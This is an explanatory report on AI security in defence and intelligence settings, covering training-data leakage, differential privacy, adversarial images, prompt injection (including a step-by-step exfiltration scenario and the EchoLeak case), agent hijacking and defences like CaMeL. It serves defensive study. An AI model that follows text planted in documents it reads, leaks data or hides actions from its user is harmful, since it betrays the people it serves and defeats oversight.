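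Knowing that a model trained on a particular text is usually worthless if the text is a public web page, but when the model belongs to a state, that fact can itself be secret. Suppose a government suspects that one of three officials is passing memos to a foreign intelligence service. It gives each official a slightly different version of the same memo and later tests which version the service's model trained on. The result points to the informant, although the government already knew every word of the memo. A man who finds that a targeting model trained on his text messages learns that someone has been intercepting them, and he can change his phone and move house.

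Membership inference does not seem to work very well on models trained from scratch on web text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. To attack one model, they trained 128 others of the same design, some with the record in question and some without it, and checked which group the target's error on that record resembled. Their main measure was the chance that a record from the training data would score higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

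When a model was trained on the usual amount of data for its size in a single pass, as is common in large training runs, the attack always scored below 0.7. On the largest model it scored 0.553, barely better than chance. Half of the candidate records were in the training data, as were 713 of the 1,000 records that the attack flagged most confidently. The attack's classification of a single record could also change when the team retrained the model with the data in a different order.

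They found no connection between membership inference and extraction. Extracting the easiest of those 713 records would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A model can therefore pass an extraction test and still reveal who was in the training data, so an agency has to test for both.

Repeating the training data helped the attacker here too. For a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's score rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten, which is a concern for fine-tuning that repeats its data.

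An attacker looking for an informant also cares more about avoiding false accusations than about the average score, so the useful measure is how many real training records an attack finds at a low false-positive rate. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) measured this on models fine-tuned on news articles in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. Their attack compares the fine-tuned model with the original, using only the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. At each of these places, it checks whether fine-tuning made the correct token more likely. In text from the training data, increases in the correct token's probability strongly outweigh decreases.

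The results depended mostly on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The table gives the share of training records that the attack found.

| Model | Full, 1% false positives | Full, 0.1% | LoRA, 1% | LoRA, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 33.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
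| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 96.1% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 98.1% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

A counterintelligence officer might have 10,000 documents, ten of which an adversary used to train a model. If the adversary fully fine-tuned the Llama model, a test with a 0.1% false positive rate would find all or nearly all of the ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so about half of the flagged documents would be real leads. If the adversary used LoRA, the same test would still wrongly flag about ten documents and would probably miss all ten that were used in training.

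LoRA is the safer choice for an agency. But its advantage shrank as the models grew, and Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting in this comparison, so it may not protect a model a hundred times larger as well. An agency can also show users only the finished text and withhold the token probabilities, which the attack needs, but this doesn't help if someone steals the weights.

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to the kind of input that produces it. The attacker needs either the model's weights or the ability to query it many times and see its confidence each time. To invert a face-recognition model, for example, an attacker can start with a grey image and gradually adjust the pixels to raise the score for one person's name. The result is a rough likeness that approximates the training data rather than reproducing an actual record.

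Inversion therefore works best when a category contains only one person or thing. The category "lorry" covers so many vehicles that inverting it would produce a blur. But if an agency has trained a vision model to recognise a single prototype aircraft that its enemy keeps in a hangar, the enemy can learn from even a rough outline that somebody has photographed the aircraft.

### Harmless records that add up to a secret

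A model can also reveal information that no single record contains. Suppose a naval base's unclassified files include a ship's maintenance schedule, its crew's leave calendar and a large order of frozen food. An assistant with access to all three can work out when the ship will sail, and that date may well be secret. Security officials call this aggregation or compilation, and US classification rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of facts even if each one is unclassified.

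Those rules were suited to compilations that took an analyst several days and produced a document someone could mark with a classification. A language model makes a new compilation for every question, and it doesn't exist until the answer appears. NSA's advice to generally classify a system's output at the level of its input therefore sets the level too low. The output reviews that DoD recommends can raise a system's level, but the new level applies to the whole system, and the next answer can still exceed it.

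An agency can have software or a person check individual answers before they leave the system. But a checker may fail to recognise a secret without already knowing it, and knowing it requires a higher clearance than the user has. The agency can instead run the whole assistant at a higher classification level from the start, but then the clerk who has to pay for the frozen-food order can't see it.

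The Pentagon is also starting to automate classification decisions. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to manage how the department classifies information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the trial succeeds, the system would become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions.

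The case for the trial is strong. The department has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, and over-classification keeps useful information from allies. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter. But AI could misclassify documents faster than people do. Faster declassification would also give an adversary more material from which to infer what is still secret, and the adversary has language models to help. A tool that judged each page separately would miss this danger, no matter how accurate it was.

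### Giving the model less to reveal

The most reliable protection is to leave data out of training, because a model cannot repeat a report it never trained on. An agency can collect less, delete what it no longer needs, and train only on what the task requires. For instance, a translation model needs examples of the language, but not the names of the people whose calls supplied those examples.

Intelligence agencies find data minimisation hard because they often can't tell in advance which records will matter. A phone number that seems irrelevant in March may turn out in September to belong to a bomber. Keeping such records in a searchable store instead of the training data is often a good compromise, provided that access rules control who can search it. Data minimisation also can't remove the web data that a bought foundation model was already trained on.

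Removing duplicates takes little effort and reduces the repetition that drives memorisation. Software easily finds exact copies, but rewritten ones are harder to detect. The same fact may appear in a raw report, a weekly summary and a minister's briefing, in different words each time. Cooper and colleagues treat a model trained on a near-duplicate as if it had trained on the original, since the content was in its training data. Removing too much can also do harm, because a model learns a fact more reliably when the fact appears more than once.

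An agency can also remove names, addresses and other identifiers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies for the view that simple anonymisation gives too little protection. For example, a report about "the deputy manager of the centrifuge hall, who studied in Hamburg" contains no name, but the man's employer could quickly identify him. Removing the job and the city as well would protect him better, but would leave a report of little use for training.

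#### Separate models for each level

If an agency does train on secret reports, it can train a separate model for each classification level and give access only to users cleared for everything in that model's training data. This is expensive, since each model needs its own computers, testing and updates, and the smallest and most secret collections may be too small to train on. It also doesn't control access within a level, where two analysts may both hold top-secret clearance but only one needs to know an operative's name. According to a summary of the original report on the Pentagon's training plan on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, experts consider such leaks between military departments harder to prevent than leaks to the public internet.

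It would be cheaper to run one model for everybody and instruct it to keep certain things from certain users. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) tested something similar by giving each of five leading models a secret word, telling it not to reveal the word, and asking for a story. The word never appeared in any story, but it affected the topic, setting and imagery. A second model matched a secret word to the correct one of two stories up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The leak disappeared in short pieces such as jokes.

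The secret in this experiment was in the model's instructions, not its training data, so the evidence is indirect. Still, if a model can't keep one word out of a short story, an agency shouldn't rely on an instruction to keep an operative's name out of a long briefing.

#### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model when they may not share their data. Each trains a copy on its own computers and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back the new version, and the cycle repeats. Three allied navies could train a submarine detector this way without showing one another their recordings.

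The navies would all have to use the same model design, label their recordings in the same way and synchronise their computers, which is slow and awkward. The arrangement protects the recordings during training, but the finished model can memorise them just as it could if they had all been stored on one server. The weight changes are computed directly from the recordings, so a dishonest server operator can sometimes use them to partly reconstruct the recordings. Encryption that reveals only the sum of the changes helps against this, but it also makes it harder to notice if a navy is sending poisoned changes.

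#### Unlearning

An agency may discover after training a model that the data included something it shouldn't have, such as a report that names a source. Retraining from scratch is again the surest repair, but engineers can reduce the work in advance by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. Removing one report then requires retraining only one of the models. However, models trained on small parts of the data tend to be less capable.

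Approximate unlearning is much quicker. Engineers train the existing model a little further to make the unwanted text less likely. It is hard to tell whether this has worked. If testers ask for the report 100,000 times and never see it, they have shown only that its probability is now low. The figures for *The Da Vinci Code* show how much memorised text can lie below that level, and Cooper and colleagues stress that a failed extraction is not evidence that the text is gone from the model. Unlearning may even expose the text it is meant to hide, because an enemy who holds the weights from before and after can compare them to find the text whose probability has fallen sharply.

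### Differential privacy

All these measures leave an agency guessing how much could still leak. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

The symbols mean the following:

- D is the training data, and D′ is the same data without one record. The rule must also hold with the two swapped.
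- M is the training procedure, which deliberately adds random noise, so the same data can produce different models. M(D) is the model that results from D.
- S is any group of possible results, for example all the models that would name the right petrol station.
- P is a probability, which comes from the noise.
- e is the constant 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 they must be equal, apart from δ. At ε = 1 one may be up to 2.7 times the other, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times.
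- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance that covers very unlikely results for which the e^ε limit fails.

Training must be almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not any one record was in the data.

For example, suppose δ is 0 and an attacker thinks a certain report is as likely to be in the data as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Examining the model multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε. The attacker can therefore be at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) certain. For ε = 1, this is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or about 73%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an attacker who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

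| ε | Most the attacker can be certain, starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

A supplier who advertises "differential privacy" promises very little unless it states ε. At ε = 8, the guarantee still allows an attacker to become nearly certain whether a particular record was in the training data. This worst case assumes the attacker knows every other record in the collection and can watch each step of training, and real attackers rarely know that much.

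The limit also covers only one record. If the same report appears k times, ε has to be multiplied by k, and δ grows too. An informant who appears in 40 reports gets almost no formal protection from a limit that applies to each report separately. An agency can treat everything about one person as a single record, but it first has to find all of it, and it has to add more noise. Differential privacy also does not prevent aggregation, because a conclusion that rests on 200 harmless documents barely changes when one of them is missing.

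#### What the noise costs

To train a model this way, engineers change how the software adjusts the model's weights. The software calculates a separate adjustment for each example and shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, so that no single example can have an unusually large effect. It then adds up the adjustments from a large batch, adds random noise to the total and uses the result to change the weights. Large batches are essential because the noise distorts the total less when more examples contribute to it.

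*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way from scratch, using batches of about 518,000 sequences on 2,048 specialised chips. The training achieved ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Tests on about a million samples of the training data detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary model in the same family showed some. The guarantee is weaker for documents that were repeated in the training data, because each copy counted as a separate record. Some documents occurred up to seven times, which raises their effective ε to as much as 14.

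Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On a set of easy school science questions, the scores were 51.8% and 71.3%. Google's team puts VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. No one appears to have since published a larger language model trained privately from the start. However, *JAX-Privacy*, a 2026 paper about the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion parameters.

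Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security because it does not protect the data from the original training. They are right about personal data from the web, but a spy agency that buys a foundation model most wants to protect the secrets in its own reports, which private fine-tuning does cover.

The more serious objection is that the protected model may not learn what the agency wants to teach it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used software to check what share of its statements the real articles supported. For articles about AI, the share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning at ε = 8, it was 31.6%, so the model had apparently gained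 nothing, even though ε = 8 is a very weak privacy guarantee. On science articles, private fine-tuning did a little better than no fine-tuning. Where the privately trained models had failed to learn something, they made false statements instead of leaving it out.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise, at ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used only five facts for each level of repetition, and the threshold may differ in a larger model. But the conflict between privacy and learning follows from the definition of differential privacy. A training procedure that hides whether one report was in the data must also hide what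 only that report says, whether that is an informant's name or the position of a missile battery.

Differential privacy therefore suits tasks where the model has to learn a general pattern from many examples, such as recognising tanks or translating a dialect. It works poorly for an intelligence assistant that is supposed to learn rare facts during training, and those facts are better kept in a document store.

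#### Synthetic data

An agency can also train a generator on its real records to produce similar artificial ones, and give only those to other teams or contractors. The artificial records are often good enough for testing software or teaching a model the layout of a form.

Synthetic records are not automatically safe, because a generator may reproduce a real report it has memorised. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this but brings back the problem of false statements. An analyst might spot an invented missile battery in a single synthetic report, but a model trained on thousands of them will learn the inventions along with everything else. Ramesh and colleagues designed their fine-tuning experiment to resemble this use of synthetic records.

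## Attacks through what a working system sees and reads

Attackers can mislead a finished model through the images and documents it processes, without tampering with its training data. These attacks do not change the model's weights, so checks of the training data and the model file do not detect them.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model get it wrong, usually in a way that wouldn't fool a person. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave the example of a stop sign with a few visual changes that a self-driving car's model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would still have known what it meant.

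To find the right change, the attacker solves an optimisation problem:

choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

- x is the original picture, stored as a long list of pixel values, and y is its correct label, such as "launcher".
- f is the trained model, whose weights the attacker leaves alone.
- δ is the change to the picture, with one number for each pixel.
- L measures the model's error, and grows as the output moves away from y.
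- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and r is the largest size the attacker allows, for instance two steps of brightness out of 255 for any pixel.

The attacker looks for the small change to an image that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible. This is roughly the reverse of training, because the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error.

Small changes can be enough because their effects add up across a picture's many pixels. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and each counts equally towards the score for "launcher". Random noise of one step per pixel mostly cancels out, typically moving the score by about 1,000 steps. If an attacker instead moves every pixel one step in the harmful direction, the score moves by a million. Real models are more complicated, but the effect is much the same.

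An attacker who has a copy of the model's weights can calculate the change δ directly. Without the weights, he can often calculate it on a similar model of his own and hope that it also works on the target. DARPA's *GARD*, which describes a research programme on such attacks, notes that they have come to require less and less knowledge of the target model.

An enemy can't edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, so he has to change the scene, perhaps with paint or a printed patch on a vehicle's roof. The patch can be conspicuous, but it has to work from different heights and angles and in different light. He therefore designs it to maximise the vision model's average error over many simulated views, though a patch that works on average may still fail in a particular encounter.

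The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, engineers work out which change to the input would most damage the current model's performance, then train the model to label the altered input correctly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reviews past results and finds that this gives meaningful protection only if the attacks are recalculated throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. For example, a model trained to withstand faint noise may still miss a launcher with a bright patch on it.

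### Laboratory results and field evidence

Researchers have known since 2014 that an attacker can manipulate a model by controlling its input, but they have mostly tested this under simplified conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

A patch will probably do worse in the field, where dust can cover it, the camera shakes, and the attacker may not know which model the system uses. Many military systems also have more than one kind of sensor. The vehicles in DARPA's tests carry colour cameras and laser rangefinders, and the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. A painted pattern that confuses a colour camera does little to hide a hot engine from a thermal camera.

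DARPA has run two programmes on the problem. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), produced tools for other researchers, including a virtual testbed and, as ExecutiveGov (2021) reported, a public dataset of physical patches. DARPA handed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). These tools let engineers compare defences under the same conditions, but they don't show how often an attack would work in war.

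DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to test self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a nine-month stage with four exercises for the ground vehicles, followed by the same for the drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. One contractor, Kitware (2026), announced a two-year contract in May 2026 that includes field tests, so the work may run into 2028.

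The lack of field evidence is only weakly reassuring, since an army that had fooled its enemy's targeting software would keep quiet about it. But armies also have cheaper options, such as netting and decoys, that require no knowledge of the model.

An attack that hides an object from the model is probably more worrying than one that makes the model mislabel it. The people who check Maven's labels may notice a lorry marked as a launcher, but they have no label to check if the model misses a launcher.

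### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. An attacker may need no mathematics to fool a model this way.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explained the cause. SQL injection is an old attack on databases. A poorly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a command instead of a name can get the database to run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database can never treat the name as a command.

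Language models have no such separation. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give priority to the user, but the marks are also tokens in that sequence, and the training sometimes fails.

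For example, suppose an analyst has an assistant that can search her agency's files.

1. A foreign intelligence service writes a report about a port, knowing that the agency will want to collect it. One passage is meant for AI assistants and not for human readers.
2. The agency collects the report and adds it to the document store. A virus scanner finds nothing, because the file contains only text.
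3. A week later, the analyst asks for a summary of recent reporting on the port. The hostile passage is among those that the search program retrieves for the model.
4. The model treats the hostile passage as part of its task. It searches for another file, about the agency's source at the port, and the software returns it because the analyst is allowed to see it.
5. The model puts details from that file into its output, in a form that gets them to somebody outside.
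6. The analyst sees a sensible summary of the port reports and moves on.

The foreign service never had an account on the system, and the access logs record only the analyst's assistant opening files she is cleared to read.

### EchoLeak

A very similar attack was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from the work of Aim Labs, the security researchers who found it.

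The attacker only had to send an employee one email, worded like an ordinary business request. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When he later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with his internal documents and followed the email's hidden instructions. It put confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the program displaying the answer automatically contacted that address. The attack got past three safeguards: a filter for malicious instructions in incoming text, a filter for outside links in Copilot's answers, and a list of sites the program was allowed to contact.

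Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both published the details on 11 June. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real victim.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from an AI product in service. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that similar weaknesses had already been found in a dozen products. He argues that all of them combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

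An agency can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three. But an intelligence assistant has to search secret files, and much of what it reads comes from hostile governments, so the agency can realistically remove only the way out. Classified networks help because they are cut off from the internet. Even on these networks, a hostile document could cause the assistant to copy a secret into a report that goes to people without the right clearance. It could also cause the assistant to leave something out of a summary, which is a failure of integrity and doesn't require a way out.

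### Agents that can send, delete and buy

Prompt injection can do more damage when the model controls an agent. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text an agent reads can use every tool the agent has, including any that send email, delete records or approve payments.

In March 2026, the Pentagon gave GenAI.mil users Agent Designer, which builds agents on Google's Gemini from a description in plain English. By mid-April, less than five weeks later, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and run them more than 1.1 million times, with about 180,000 runs a week, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That averages about 11 runs per agent, and since a popular agent can account for thousands of runs, most must hardly have been used. An agent that its maker has forgotten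 is a risk if it still has access to files.

Many of the popular AI agents draft routine documents, such as lessons-learned reports, for a person to review. They work only on unclassified networks for now. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that classified and top secret networks would come later.

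The Army wants to give agents more freedom. Under its Project Griffin, agents would read data from sensors across its networks and act against intruders automatically, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). In the same article, an Army official worried that vulnerable agents would leave the service more exposed. The worry is justified because an intruder chooses much of the text that such an agent reads, including the file names and web requests recorded in logs.

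How often prompt injection works depends a lot on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition backed by the British and American AI institutes and several AI companies. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

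Both models are now old, and the competitors had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks, because they could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 emails would succeed is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Defenders could notice the failed attempts, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

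### Training models to resist, and filtering what they read

Developers also use adversarial training on language models. They show a model documents with planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. Models trained this way do well on standard tests, which mostly repeat known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested several defences with attacks adapted to each one. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had "essentially no protection" against these attacks. A supplier's test score is therefore weak evidence of security unless the testers were free to design new attacks against that product.

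Filters scan text for planted instructions before it reaches the model. They catch crude attempts, but attackers can keep rewording an instruction, and EchoLeak got through a filter built for this purpose. David C warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. He thinks better of clearly marking outside text as data, which makes attacks harder but does not prevent them.

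Willison (2025) argues that a security measure that works 99% of the time isn't good enough, and points out that separating commands from data protects databases completely when programmers do it properly. This is a strong argument against relying on a filter alone, because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks it misses. An agency still has reason to use a filter, since each blocked attempt takes up the attacker's time and may expose him.

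### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Ordinary software that the model can't override provides stronger protection. In clearance-aware document search, each passage is stored with the access rules of its source document. When an analyst asks a question, the search program checks those rules against her clearance and assignments, and passes the model only the passages she could have opened herself. The model never receives the other passages, so no prompt can make it reveal them.

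The program has to repeat the check at every search. If it checks only when the analyst logs in, someone who leaves a project in the morning can keep reading its files all afternoon.

This check works well against curious or careless colleagues, but EchoLeak shows its limit. Copilot could read only the files the employee could read, and those were the files the attacker wanted. The check also does not prevent aggregation, since the assistant can still reveal a secret by combining permitted documents.

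David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. This stricter rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and another developer. An assistant that has just read an email from a stranger could then do only what the agency would let the stranger do. In the port example, the model could still summarise the hostile report, but the software would refuse its request for the file on the source. The rule would also greatly limit the assistant's usefulness, because the analyst could no longer ask it to compare the foreign report with secret ones, which may be the main reason she wanted it.

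Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives an example of what can happen without it. An organisation grants a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them.

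The guidance recommends that each agent have its own identity and keys, that software check the agent's permissions at every action, and that no agent be able to edit the logs or extend its own permissions. It also recommends a register of approved agents that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running, which would help with the thousands of agents that Pentagon staff have built and barely used.

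Agents can still be useful under these limits. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a system that enforces limits on delegated authority from outside the model reduced the share of tasks completed in interactive use by 8.6 percentage points. But an agent that has to send email can be tricked into sending the wrong email, even if the agency tightly restricts everything else.

### Asking a person first

An agency can sensibly require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, but that person has to know what the agent is doing. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. In one, a planted instruction made an email assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looked normal. The full record of the agent's actions would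 have revealed this, but few users read such long logs.

Approval therefore works better if ordinary software writes the request. The request should show the recipient and attachment taken from the command the agent is about to run, rather than the model's description of that command. People also stop reading requests that come too often. At 180,000 runs a week, even one request per run would mean 180,000 decisions, most of them about harmless drafts.

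### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to limit the damage when hostile text fools a model, since this will sometimes happen. It divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. The second reads the documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against security policies before every action.

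Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of the port report to be sent to her chief. The first model writes a program that fetches the report, has the second model summarise it, and sends the summary to the chief. Hostile text in the report can make the summary false, but a planted instruction to send a copy elsewhere has no effect, because the program has no such step and the first model wrote it without reading the report.

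The policies are needed when a document supplies a detail of the plan. If the analyst asks the agent to reply to the address given in the report, the attacker can choose the address without changing any of the plan's steps. A policy could then block the reply if it contained secret material and the address belonged to someone without clearance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the CaMeL design on teams of agents running on five models. They ran each model on 949 tasks with planted instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while the newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into the GPT-5.5 result, because the test used a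 fixed set of attacks and stronger ones might have worked.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The first model has to write the whole program before any documents are read, so it can't follow up on anything unexpected in them. This is a serious drawback in intelligence work, where one report often determines which report to read next.

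These tests also left the security policies switched off, and CaMeL seems to lose more of its usefulness when they are on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that without the policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on a single-agent version of the test and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the system that *SecureClaw* proposes. The adapter needed to connect CaMeL to the test may account for some of the failures.

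The few attacks that still succeeded in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues all happened when one agent passed work to another. The first agent correctly treated a document as untrusted but then included part of it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Passing such text through a separate channel stopped all these attacks but reduced usefulness by another 3.2 points. The weakness matters to the Army's cyber command, which has planned an entire network protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

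Any design of this type leaves some gaps. If a user tells an agent to read a file and do what it says, the file's author gives the orders with the user's permission. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are also vulnerable to the altered images that fool vision models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents, and a change to the pixels got past even its strongest check.

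### Official advice and the Pentagon's plans

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully removed the way SQL injection can be. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, and not to use a language model where they couldn't tolerate the remaining risk. The test results support him. The defences that depend on the model's own judgement have failed against determined attackers, and the ones that work do so by removing some of the agent's useful capabilities.

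The allied guidance of May 2026 tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote it. Yet two weeks earlier the Pentagon had celebrated having 103,000 agents on a platform cleared for sensitive unclassified information, and it already planned to put agents on top secret networks.

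Pentagon officials reply that the platform has passed strict security checks and that delay is dangerous too. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, said the military is in a race and can't take five to ten years to adopt something new. This argument is fair for agents that draft reports for an officer to read, but much weaker for agents that act on their own, because an adversary who can write to them may be able to use their speed against the Pentagon.

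## Theft of models and stored data

A thief can copy an AI system's files without changing how the system works, so its owner may not notice for years. The files worth stealing include the model weights, the training data, the document store and the logs of what users asked.

### What a thief gains

A model's weights hold most of what its developer paid for in training. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's design, which he can sometimes work out from the file. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are long out of date, but running a stolen model still costs far less than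 training one.

Whoever steals a model can also remove its safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry group on protecting AI companies. Someone who steals an army's model can test camouflage and decoys on it in private until some work. An agency that fine-tunes a public model on secret reports still has to guard its own version, because the model may have memorised secrets from the reports.

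Stolen training data shows what an agency has collected. A set of labelled aerial photographs reveals which vehicles the agency can recognise, and the angles and dates may show which satellite took them. An enemy that finds no picture of its newest launcher can guess that the model won't recognise it.

Prompts can be just as revealing. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an assistant about a shipping company, then about the night shifts at a port, and then which customs officials there have gambling debts. Her questions contain no secret documents, but a foreign service that reads them learns which company is under suspicion and that somebody may be about to recruit a customs official. It can then reroute the cargo and start watching the officials.

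Stolen search records can be sensitive even when all the documents searched are public. Intruders breached a CIA and ODNI system for open-source intelligence in November 2026, and any search records they took would show what the analysts were looking for.

An AI assistant's logs may be the most convenient thing to steal. Someone who copies a document store has to search millions of pages, whereas the logs contain the passages that analysts needed, often with a summary. Operators need logs to detect drift and attacks, but they can delete them sooner and store them apart from the system that produces them.

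RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods used to improve models. These methods are harder to protect than files because they exist in people's heads as well as in code and documents, and an engineer can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### How thieves get in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and attackers have used most of them against real organisations. Many are ordinary burglary or hacking and work equally well on stored reports and logs.

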